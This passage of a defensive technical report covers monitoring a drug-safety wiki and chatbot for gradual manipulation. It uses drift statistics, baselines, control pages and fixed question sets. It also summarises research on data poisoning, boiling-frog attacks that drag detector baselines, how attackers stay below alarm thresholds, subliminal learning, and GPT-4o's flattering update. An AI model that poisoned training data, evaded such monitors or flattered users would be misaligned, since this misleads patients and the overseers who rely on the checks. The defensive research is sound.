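$$HC=\max_{k}\;\frac{\sqrt N\,\bigl(k/N-p_{(k)}\bigr)}{\sqrt{p_{(k)}\bigl(1-p_{(k)}\bigr)}}.$$

Analysts usually take the maximum over roughly the smallest fifth of the p-values. Suppose ten of 100 pages have p-values between 0.01 and 0.02. None would pass the usual correction for 100 comparisons, which requires a value below 0.0005. But chance would produce only two p-values below 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so ten is 5.7 standard deviations above expectation. The method also flags every page with a p-value up to the point where the maximum occurs. Here it would flag all ten, and about two of those could be there by chance.

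Donoho and Jin designed their method for a single test. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) adapts it for continuous monitoring. The adapted method computes a CUSUM for each stream, converts the totals into p-values and recalculates $HC$ at every step. Gong, Kipnis and Xie simulated 100 independent streams and set each method to one false alarm per 5,000 steps. The table gives the average delay in steps.

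| Streams affected | Higher criticism | Smallest p-value only | Sum of all log p-values | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 613.0 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The mixture test, by Yao Xie and David Siegmund, assumes that each stream has a certain chance of being affected. Higher criticism is the better choice when up to five streams have changed, and the mixture test does better from about ten. The advantage of higher criticism over the smallest p-value is modest, and it almost disappears with 10,000 streams. Plain summing fails when a single stream changes, which is the largest difference in the table.

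Anyone using higher criticism should check which formula their software uses. Gong and colleagues print a variant with $k/N$ instead of $p_{(k)}$ in the denominator. With 100 streams and their settings, that variant cannot exceed 5, yet they list an alarm threshold of 9.93, so their simulations probably used the original formula. They describe higher criticism as robust to mild dependence between the p-values, but strong shared noise would still produce many small p-values at once.

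### Keeping false discoveries in check

Separate detectors for many pages produce many false alarms. If each of the company's 5,000 pages has a CUSUM with a ten-year interval between false alarms, the wiki gets about 1.4 false alarms a day. To cut this to one a month, each page would need an interval of 150,000 days, or about 410 years. The longer interval raises the detection delay only from 13 days to 20 for a shift of 1, but from 430 days to about 1,130 for a shift of 0.1.

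Instead of the number of false alarms, the defender can try to limit their share. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported pages that are in fact honest. If $R$ is the number of reported pages and $V$ the number of honest ones among them, it is

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{V}{\max(1,R)}\right].$$

A reviewer can accept two legitimate pages in a list of 20 flagged pages, but not if those two are the whole list.

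*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that continuous monitoring cannot keep the false discovery rate low in every situation. Any detector with a finite false-alarm interval eventually goes off, even if nobody has tampered with anything. If the defender stops to investigate at that first alarm, every flagged page is untampered and the false discovery rate is 100%. A longer interval delays the alarm but doesn't lower that rate.

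Their compromise, called error over patience, divides the error rate by the expected length of the monitoring. A defender who wants at most 10% false discoveries and expects to monitor for up to 365 days before reporting sets the limit at

$$\alpha=\frac{0.10}{365}\approx0.00027\text{ per day}.$$

This also guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least $1/\alpha=3{,}650$ days for the whole collection, instead of for each page.

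To stay within the limit, the defender keeps a measure of evidence for each of the $K$ pages, such as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic or $e^{W}$, where $W$ is the CUSUM total. The defender then reports the $k$ most suspicious pages, using the largest $k$ for which each of those pages has a value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$. With 5,000 pages, a single suspicious page needs a CUSUM total of 16.7, while ten pages that look suspicious together need only 14.4 each. The guarantee holds even if the pages are correlated, provided each page's measure remains valid when the decision to stop can depend on all the others. In practice, this again requires a good model of the shared noise.

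Identifying which pages have been altered takes more evidence than detecting that some have been. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's experiments, detectors that only raise a general alarm could raise it sooner at the same false-alarm interval. The company could therefore use a pooled total or higher criticism for the first warning across all its drug-safety pages, and wait for the stricter test before treating any page, or the people who edited it, as suspect.

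## Separating hostile drift from honest change

CUSUM would raise the same alarm over the forty Dorvexin edits whether they were hostile or an honest response to a new trial.

### Detectors for concept drift

Engineers who run models on live data face a similar problem with concept drift, a change over time in the data a system receives, whatever its cause. If $x$ is an input and $y$ the right answer to it, drift means that the joint probability $P_t(x,y)$ depends on the time $t$. In virtual drift, the inputs change but the right answers don't, as when staff start asking the chatbot more questions about kidneys. In real drift, the right answer to the same question changes, for instance because of a new trial, and someone who slowly rewrites the Dorvexin page is imitating this kind of change.

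Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe more than a dozen detectors. One of the oldest, the Page–Hinkley test, is a relative of CUSUM. It adds up how far each value $x_i$ lies above the average so far, $\bar x_i$, minus a small allowance $\delta$. It raises an alarm when the total has climbed more than $\lambda$ above its lowest point:

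$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i-\bar x_i-\delta),\qquad m_t-\min_{s\le t}m_s>\lambda.$$

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no prior description of normal data because it estimates averages from the data it receives. It keeps a stretch of recent data and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the two differ too much, ADWIN reports a drift and drops the older part. Two-sample tests can compare whole distributions instead of averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large.

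None of these methods uses information about the cause of a change. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, points out that most definitions of drift don't distinguish which part of the process that generates the data has changed. In Barboza's simulations, changes in different parts left different statistical patterns, so a detector might eventually narrow down the source of a change, though not the editor's intention.

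The number of alarms a drift detector raises doesn't separate hostile drift from honest drift. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, flipped labels in a stream of network traffic from household devices and ran a common drift detector on the errors of several classifiers. With one classifier, the detector raised 13 alarms when the data were clean and 13 when 40% of the training labels were false. With another, the count rose from 0 to 15.

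Many systems respond to a drift alarm by replacing the old model with one trained on the most recent data. This is sensible when customers' tastes have changed, but if someone has manipulated the data, retraining makes matters worse because the new model is trained on the manipulated data.

### Drift that someone causes on purpose

Korycki and Krawczyk divide adversarial drift, which an attacker causes deliberately, into two types. In instance-based attacks, the attacker scatters single corrupted examples through the stream, which can slow or distort a model's adaptation to real changes. In concept-based attacks, the false examples form a coherent pattern that looks like a new development, so they can also trigger retraining when nothing has actually changed. Slow manipulation has features of both. The Dorvexin edits, for example, arrive one at a time but all support the same false claim.

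To compare the two types, Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, with between one million and 9.6 million examples each. They paired five existing drift detectors with the same classifier. When they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels at random, accuracy dropped but remained acceptable. At higher rates, up to 25%, accuracy often fell close to that of random guessing. They then injected 10 to 100 small false concepts of 250 examples each. One hundred of these make up only about 2.5% of the shortest streams, yet the classifier did worse than random guessing with every existing detector.

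Their own detector held up much better on all 12 streams. It trains a small neural network to reproduce typical data and checks whether the network's errors follow a new trend, while limiting the influence of examples that look corrupted. The method assumes that poisoned data looks different from most honest data. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that real drift becomes steadily more common as the stream continues, while attacks come in bursts and make up a small part of the data. A patient manipulator violates both assumptions, because each edit looks ordinary and the false version gradually becomes dominant. The experiments also used random flips and computer-generated concepts in numerical data, not edited text.

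An attacker can also adapt to the detector. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, studied attackers who send test inputs to a classifier to learn what it accepts, then design inputs that get through. This is evasion rather than poisoning, since the attacker doesn't change the training data. One existing detector counted how many inputs fell in the region where the classifier was uncertain. The simulated attackers avoided that region, so the detector missed the attack on all four datasets.

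Sethi and Kantardzic divided the available features between two models, one that answers users and one that runs in secret. An attacker can learn to fool the public model but gets no feedback from the hidden one, so the two begin to disagree. When disagreement rises, the system asks a person to label some inputs and confirms drift only if accuracy has fallen. On a set of about 11,000 web pages, some of them fraudulent, average accuracy was 68.5% with the old detector and 91.3% with the hidden model. The system with the hidden model needed labels for only 2.5% of the stream.

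Part of this applies to a wiki, where an editor can see which edits others revert and adjust the next one. It therefore makes sense to run some checks whose results editors never see. But secrecy is unreliable when the manipulator may be an insider, so a defender should also know what protection remains if the manipulator knows everything.

### A baseline that absorbs the manipulation

Most detectors have to update their baseline for normal data, or honest change would constantly trigger false alarms. If they update it from manipulated data, however, the manipulation becomes part of the baseline.

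Suppose a measure of how permissive the Dorvexin page sounds rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and the company wants an alarm when it is 3 standard deviations above the baseline. If the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, those days are on average 15.5 days old, so the gap settles at $0.02\times15.5=0.31$ standard deviations and stays there however long the manipulation lasts. If the baseline is instead frozen at the average from before the manipulation began, the gap keeps growing. The table leaves out daily noise.

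| Day of the manipulation | Gap to previous 30 days | Gap to previous 365 days | Gap to frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 0.31 | 2.39 | 3.00 (alarm) |
| 211 | 0.31 | 3.01 (alarm) | 4.22 |
| 365 | 0.31 | 3.66 | 7.30 |

With a rolling baseline of $w$ days and a daily rise of $r$, the gap cannot exceed $r(w+1)/2$. With a 30-day baseline, a manipulator can avoid the alarm by keeping the daily rise below about 0.19, almost ten times the rate in the example. A 365-day baseline catches the example but misses a rise of 0.01 a day, which a frozen baseline catches on day 300.

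Frozen baselines keep raising false alarms after a legitimate change. Suppose the company introduces a new page template on day 100 that raises the measure by 4 on every page. The 30-day baseline raises alarms for eight days and then adapts. The frozen baselines raise an alarm on all 5,000 pages every day until someone resets them. The reset also erases evidence, because manipulation had by then raised the Dorvexin page by 2.0, and the new baseline includes that rise. The page then takes another 150 days to trigger an alarm, on day 250 instead of day 150.

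Honest change can also be slow. If staff gradually adopt a writing assistant that softens their prose by 0.02 standard deviations a day, the frozen baseline raises an alarm on day 150, just as it does for the manipulation.

Waiting for proof before each update would help, but proof may come late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this problem in fraud detection, where poisoned data can enter the next round of retraining before anyone knows which transactions were fraudulent. It concludes that monitoring alone can't solve the problem. In the Dorvexin case, proof might not come until a patient is injured.

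In 2009, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied a detector that looked for unusual traffic on a large computer network and was regularly retrained on recent traffic. They showed that an attacker could add slightly more junk traffic each week until the detector accepted a later attack as normal. They called this a "boiling frog" attack and proposed a detector based on statistics that are less sensitive to extreme values.

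### How far an attacker can drag the baseline

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out the limits of gradual manipulation against one simple detector. The detector represents each item as a point and takes the average of past points as the centre of normal data. It rejects any new point farther than a radius $r$ from the centre, and each accepted point moves the centre a little. An attacker can therefore drag the centre step by step by submitting points just inside the radius. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the method and the detector's current state, so its guarantees don't depend on secrecy.

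Let $D_i$ be the distance, in radii, by which the attacker has moved the centre after adding $i$ points, and let $n$ be the number of points at the start. If the detector remembers everything, each new point counts for less than the one before, and

$$D_i\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\ge n\left(e^{D_i}-1\right).$$

The effort grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector keeps a fixed number $n$ of points, each new point has the same weight, and the effort grows only linearly ($D_i=i/n$). The next table lists the number of points an attacker needs when $n=1{,}000$ and no honest data arrive in the meantime.

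| Distance in radii | Unlimited memory | Window of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory has the same drawback as a frozen baseline, because honest change also takes ever longer to move the centre. Kloft and Laskov found a better compromise in limiting the attacker's share of the new data, $\nu$. Each hostile point pushes the centre outwards by $1/n$ of a radius, while each honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The two forces balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement never exceeds

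$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

even if the attack goes on forever. With a 5% share, the attacker can move the centre by about 0.05 radii.

This simple version assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. In reality, some of them fall outside the boundary as the centre moves, and the pull back weakens. The main theorem therefore adds a second safeguard. If the share of honest points that the detector rejects rises above a limit $\alpha$, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe version. The bound then becomes

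$$E(D_i)\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\nu=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.005$ this is about 0.058, hardly more than before.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 types of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. They then simulated one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, which failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. This closely matches the prediction, but only for one attack on one server.

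The bound is hard to apply to a corpus because it assumes that honest data keep arriving around the original centre, as web requests do. Honest colleagues don't keep restating the old kidney warning, so little pulls the Dorvexin page back towards it. The attacker's share also depends on where the defender measures it. The forty edits are 0.4% of all edits to the wiki, which would limit the displacement of a wiki-wide baseline to 0.004 radii. If honest staff made only twenty other edits to the Dorvexin page, the attacker's share there would be two thirds and the bound 2 radii. The wiki-wide baseline is therefore hard to shift, but it is too coarse to show the change. A baseline learned from one page's own history is more sensitive but easy to shift. One possible solution is to learn what is normal for a page partly from other pages.

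In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that adding more poisoned samples could make an attack less successful, because some detectors learned to distinguish those samples from normal software.

### A test on simulated robots

The most direct recent experiments on the speed of drift come from robot control rather than text. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained four simulated walking robots, each with a model that predicted its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong corrupted the readings increasingly with each step and used three kinds of detector to monitor the model's prediction errors over the remaining 700 steps.

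The detectors almost never reacted below a certain rate of drift, and almost always reacted slightly above it. Larger prediction models did not change this. The threshold depended on the robot and the settings, and varied about tenfold for one robot. The experiment probably exaggerates how safe an attacker is below the threshold. The detectors compared errors with a baseline from before the drift, and a steadily growing error would have become larger in a longer run, so a defender with more time might have caught slower changes.

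Hong also tested errors that swung back and forth and cancelled out over each cycle, and no detector caught them at any strength. Hong concludes that such drift leaves no usable trace in the prediction errors, but the comparison was uneven. At the same nominal strength, the growing error grew to 700 times the peak of the swinging one. Cancellation is still a risk for a corpus. If a manipulator softens the warning for Dorvexin and strengthens the one for a competing drug, the wiki's average tone stays the same while both pages become wrong. Measuring pages and claims separately before averaging is safer.

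One robot, which hops on a single leg, often fell before any detector could react. At one strength, it fell after an average of 25 steps, with no alarm. A single dangerous sentence in a drug guide could likewise do harm long before a trend became visible. In these tests, CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift, because the prediction errors were unsteady even under normal conditions. Edit data may be just as unsteady, which is another reason to try a detector on old data first.

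### Control pages

A control page resembles the monitored page, but the suspected manipulator has no reason to change it. Control pages work like the comparison group that removed shared noise from the pooled scores. Economists similarly judge the effect of a new law by comparing the region where it applies with neighbouring regions.

In the template example, the Dorvexin page's score is 6.0 on day 100, with 4.0 from the template and 2.0 from the manipulation. If the scores of twenty control pages have risen by an average of 4.0, the company can subtract that average instead of resetting the baseline. This leaves 2.0, and the alarm comes on day 150, as it would have without the template change. If the pages' noise is independent, subtracting the average of twenty controls makes the Dorvexin score only about 2% noisier.

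Good control pages share the monitored page's template, team and rate of editing, and they changed in step with it during a period that someone has checked. The defender should choose them before any alarm, since an investigator who picks them afterwards can find a set that supports almost any suspicion. Keeping the list from editors makes it harder for an attacker to manipulate the controls too. Two groups of controls, such as pages on similar drugs and pages on unrelated ones, help narrow down the explanation for any drift.

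| What changed | Honest explanation to check | Hostile explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Dorvexin page | A new trial or ruling on Dorvexin | Edits meant to promote Dorvexin |
| Dorvexin and similar drugs | A new guideline for kidney patients | A campaign for the whole class of drugs |
| Nearly all pages | A new template or writing tool | A takeover of the wiki |

Every row still has an honest explanation, so control pages alone can't distinguish manipulation from honest change. They rule out causes that many pages share, but a real discovery about one drug looks the same as manipulation of that drug's page. They also fail if the manipulator has been editing the controls. None of the drift studies above tested control pages on a corpus, so the case for them rests on this reasoning and on their use in other fields.

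### Outside events and expected dates

If the official prescribing information hasn't changed, that is one reason to question an edit. The defender can extend this check to trials, rulings and product recalls by keeping a dated list of them and noting whether a change to the page followed one. Suppose 80% of honest rewrites follow a relevant event within a month, but only 20% of hostile ones do. If one alarm in ten is hostile, the prior odds that an alarm is hostile are 1 to 9. Finding no event multiplies these odds by $0.8/0.2=4$, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Finding an event divides the prior odds by 4, which lowers the probability to about 3%.

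That is useful for deciding which alarms to examine first, but not for accusing anyone. The figures are invented, so a company would have to estimate its own from past changes. A clever manipulator will wait for an event and use it as an excuse, and then the timing proves nothing. The Dorvexin editors had such an excuse in the newer, smaller trial they cited. The event therefore has to justify what was changed, and a trial with few kidney patients doesn't justify a recommendation for all of them.

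For facts that change on a schedule, a calendar of expected updates like RAGShield's takes few resources and is easy to explain, but an attacker can use it to decide when to act.

Regular cycles are easier to handle because they cancel out when each comparison window covers a full cycle. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings from consecutive time windows. With one-day windows, the detector reacted to weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, which each included a weekend, it mainly found the leak. Similarly, a company whose staff tidy up the wiki at the end of each quarter could compare whole quarters.

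### Baselines of several ages

Windows that remove an honest cycle also hide any manipulation with the same rhythm. Hinder and colleagues worked out which changes each common choice of windows misses. Two adjacent sliding windows miss any pattern that repeats exactly once per window. A fixed reference window also misses such a pattern if the pattern's average equals that of the reference data. A growing reference window misses only changes within its initial period, and only if the data afterwards stay constant at that period's average. When a defender combines detectors, a change stays hidden only if all of them miss it.

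Their proof assumes unlimited data, so even the smallest gap counts as a detection. With real noise, the steady gap of 0.31 in the earlier example would be undetectable. This strengthens the case for combining a recent baseline with an old one, because they fail for different reasons. Together they can also show whether a change was sudden or gradual. After a sudden step, the gap to the previous month is large and then disappears, whereas during a slow rise it stays small while the gap to last year's version grows. A slow rise doesn't prove bad faith, as the writing assistant example shows, but it rules out causes that would have acted overnight.

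Each additional baseline brings more false alarms. If normal scores are bell-shaped, an honest page scores more than 3 standard deviations above its mean on about one day in 740. Across 5,000 pages, that is nearly seven false alarms a day for one baseline and up to 20 for three, though many would fall on the same pages. Old baselines also need maintenance by someone who knows the page's history, because a version from three years ago may differ from today's for dozens of good reasons.

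### What a human reviewer can decide

A pharmacist, unlike any of these methods, can read the trial and judge whether the page describes it correctly. This takes perhaps an hour for a difficult claim, so the other checks are most useful for ranking the alarms for review. The reviewer should see the January and December wordings side by side, with the control pages and any outside events.

Reviewers can also fail. Chinese Wikipedia's editors gave Zhemao an award, and on Croatian Wikipedia the administrators were themselves the manipulators. For an important page, the reviewer should come from outside the team that edits it. So should anyone who can reset a baseline, since after a reset everything up to that day counts as normal. The company should record who approved each reset and on what evidence.

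The reviewer can correct the page before establishing the editors' motives. If the evidence doesn't support the new advice on Dorvexin, the reviewer can restore the old warning while someone investigates whether the editors were hostile or careless. If the evidence does support it, the reviewer can approve the new wording as the baseline, even if some of its editors had ulterior motives.

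## Checking a model's answers and its fine-tuning data over time

If every check on the wiki fails, the company can still catch the manipulation in its chatbot's answers. Asking the chatbot every month whether kidney patients can take Dorvexin would have revealed the change. Such questions matter even more for a model that is updated from a fine-tuning stream, because it has no page that a pharmacist could reread.

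### A fixed set of questions

The company can write a few hundred questions, verify the correct answers, and ask the chatbot the questions after every update to the wiki, the model or the search software. Most questions should cover claims that would do harm if wrong. The rest should be controls on subjects nobody has a reason to manipulate. If the control answers change too, the cause is probably something general, such as a new model.

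A question helps detect manipulation only if the model's answer rarely changes by chance. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, note that a model may contradict itself because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the answers. They wrote 175 questions that avoid both problems, collected 20 answers to each, and used another model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. The standard OpenAI and Anthropic models took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model, so well-chosen questions leave fairly little random variation.

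Each claim needs test questions in several wordings. "Can kidney patients take Dorvexin?" may retrieve a different passage from "Is Dorvexin safe with reduced renal function?", and a manipulator may have changed only one of those passages. Some of the questions should also stay secret, because an editor who knows them can keep their answers correct, for example by leaving the old warning in an FAQ entry that matches a question's wording. The questions must also stay out of the training data, or the model may learn the expected answers.

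The company should also keep a frozen reference, a copy of the model and the corpus from a date when someone had checked both, and ask it the same questions in each test. If its results change, the fault lies in the test, perhaps because the company has upgraded the model that grades the answers.

Any such set covers only the problems its writers thought of. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from automated tests and a small user trial generally looked good, but no test before launch measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw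 it within days. It therefore seems wise to have a few experienced people talk freely with each new version and to take even their vague complaints seriously.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose that in January 5% of the chatbot's answers allow kidney patients to take Dorvexin, because the model sometimes misreads the warning. In March, after "must not" has become "should not" in the warning, the true rate is 8%. If the company collects 100 answers from each version, the difference between the two sample rates has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point increase it is trying to detect.

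The number of answers needed from each version is roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two frequencies. Setting $z_\alpha=1.96$ allows a false alarm in 5% of comparisons without a real change, and $z_\beta=0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 5% and 8%, this comes to

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\times(0.0475+0.0736)}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}055.$$

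If the company has sampled a frozen reference version so often that the 5% estimate is practically exact, it needs only about 480 answers from the new version. Both versions should get the same mix of question wordings, since some wordings produce the wrong answer more often than others.

Twenty answers per question, as in the coherence study, are enough to detect a change in a model's usual answer, but far too few to detect a small shift in how often it gives each answer. An answer the model gives 8% of the time would be missing from about a fifth of samples of twenty.

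Checking more claims also produces more false alarms. With 200 claims and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, every update would produce about ten. Dividing the 5% by 200 fixes this but raises the number of answers needed to about 2,700 per claim, or more than half a million per version. A company would probably reserve the large samples for a few dozen dangerous claims and add up weaker evidence on the others across updates. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that gives a model a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence this way, using statistics that let the user stop at any time.

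Some models also output the probability of each possible next word, or token, which carries more information than a single sampled answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested only one token per prompt and compared the average log-probabilities over time. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. This method can show that a model has changed, but not whether its advice on Dorvexin is worse. It would be most useful for noticing unannounced upgrades by the model's supplier.

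### Swapping only the corpus or only the model

Suppose the company upgraded its language model in February, while the Dorvexin editors were changing the wiki. The rise from 5% to 8% could then come from the upgrade or from the wiki. To separate the two effects, the company can ask the question with all four combinations of the old and new model and the old and new corpus.

| Source of the change | Old model, old corpus | Old model, new corpus | New model, old corpus | New model, new corpus |
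|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 5% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Model | 5% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Only the two together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

The pattern in the bottom row could arise if the new model follows retrieved text more closely than the old one did, and so passes on a softened warning that the old one had ignored. The manipulation was already there, and the upgrade exposed it. To measure this joint effect, the company has to compare all four figures at once:

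$$(p_{\text{new,new}}-p_{\text{new,old}})-(p_{\text{old,new}}-p_{\text{old,old}}),$$

where the first label is the model and the second the corpus. Because the noise in all four adds up, the test needs about 1,900 answers per combination.

The old corpus has to include its embeddings and search software, or a change in the search software would look like a change in the text. A supplier may withdraw an old model, so a company that rents its chatbot should keep a reference model that it can run itself. The swap identifies the component responsible but not anyone's motive, because an honest revision of the Dorvexin page would produce the same top row.

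Models can also drift from one version to the next without manipulation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. A single mention was harmless, but after the launch of GPT-5.1 the frequency of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it kept rising in later models. OpenAI found the source by splitting the answers by personality setting. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the reward used to train it favoured answers with such words. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written text as training data. A defender who knew only that the frequency was rising could easily have suspected a manipulation campaign.

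### Feedback from one user

Honest ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Hillel and colleagues tested what a hostile user could do with the same rating buttons, using models with 7 billion parameters. Their simulated user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then upvoted the statement whenever it appeared. In the main test, 200 of the 2,000 feedback records came from this user and the rest came from an ordinary dataset. The researchers then trained the model on all 2,000 records, which would change its answers for every user.

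In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% after, or 65% with a variant of the method. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Diluting the hostile records helped little. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary records, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

The effect was much weaker on open questions. When the researchers asked what the animal was without offering any choices, the model kept to its original answer. False answers to open questions about invented facts and news appeared only at much higher volumes, and 5,000 hostile records out of 10,000 produced them in only 16% of cases. Insecure code was easier to induce, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 records. With another training method, the reported effects were 11% on multiple-choice questions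 and 5% on open ones.

These were small models in a simulation, and commercial services may have safeguards that the experiment lacked. Asking a model to choose between the true and the false claim about Dorvexin may reveal a shift well before staff would notice one in its ordinary answers. A fixed set of test questions should therefore include both forced choices and ordinary questions.

### Harmless examples with a joint effect

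Reading each training example before using it can fail to keep poison out. *MemPoison* showed how this happens with an agent's memory, and work on fine-tuning has found a similar problem. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were each innocuous but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model began to identify as Hitler and express extreme views. In another of their experiments, the training answers were 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book. The model also responded in a 19th-century manner on unrelated subjects, although the effect was much weaker in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

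Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues tested the Hitler model again in 2026 and found the persona less coherent than it had seemed. Asked "Who are you?", the model often claimed to be the chancellor of Germany, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" To measure such confusion, they computed

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the 20 answers that take position $k$. $H$ is zero if all the answers agree. Across the narrowly trained models in the study, the average $H$ was 0.10 to 0.85 higher than in standard models, which multiplies the effective number of positions per question by 1.1 to 2.3. A rise in contradictions might therefore serve as a warning sign. It could easily be missing in a real stream, though, because mixing ordinary data into two of the training sets brought consistency back to normal.

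The closest experiment to the Dorvexin case is in Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. One of its training sets was 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Every claim had research behind it and every dose was within the range studied, but the text emphasised whatever would sell the product. Training GPT-4.1 on this set lowered its score for pushing back against dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.59. Another set contained 200 dry, defensible answers on economics with a right-wing slant. The resulting model made extreme statements in 28% of its answers to neutral questions about social groups, compared with none for the original model. Its score on a mathematics test hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed the problem.

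The three researchers found these shifts by comparing the trained model with the original. For each question $p$, they computed

$$\Delta(p)=\bar s_{\text{new}}(p)-\bar s_{\text{old}}(p),$$

the difference between the average scores of repeated answers. They included control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, and those barely moved. They also found a cheap preview. Putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction as training did, though by less. A developer could run the question set this way on each new batch of data before training on it. For false facts, as opposed to political slant, someone would first have to test whether the preview works.

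Harmless facts can also have a joint effect when a model merely reads them, which matters for agents that recall stored notes. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, put up to 32 innocuous facts about a person into a model's prompt and checked whether it adopted that person's identity. Using only facts about Hitler, they then trained the model to answer as it would have without them. Two of their four training methods stopped it from adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which had not been used in training. One of the two also worsened its behaviour with harmless personas. An agent is supposed to use its memory, so a defence that trains it to ignore what it recalls would need careful limits.

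### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader who saw the whole dataset might have spotted the theme in the experiments so far, but not in "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model is told to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of random numbers. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers. A "student" model, usually a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

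Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per animal and 5,000 test answers per student. In one model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. It was strongest with a medium-sized add-on, weaker with a very small or very large one, and absent when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the prompt. Without them, the student that had mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9%. Llama 3.1, one of the model families they tried, showed no effect.

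A shared base model seems to matter a great deal, but it may not be essential. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent between copies of one model, and cites evidence that it can also occur between different models when the training questions cover many subjects. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores a judging model gives, in some combinations of trait and student but not others, even though the student never sees the judge's text. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly when each new model trains on the previous model's output.

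The Dorvexin editors do not need any of this, since they can write about the drug directly. The risk is greater for a company that buys model-written training data or lets one model grade another. Defences are still at an early stage. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering by meaning may not be enough and studies a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing preventive methods work only if the developer knows which trait to prevent. A question set has the same limitation, since one written for a drug-safety chatbot is unlikely to include questions about an unrelated topic such as wolves. The simplest precaution for now is to avoid training data written by a model of the same family as the one being trained, unless the developer generated the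 data itself.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

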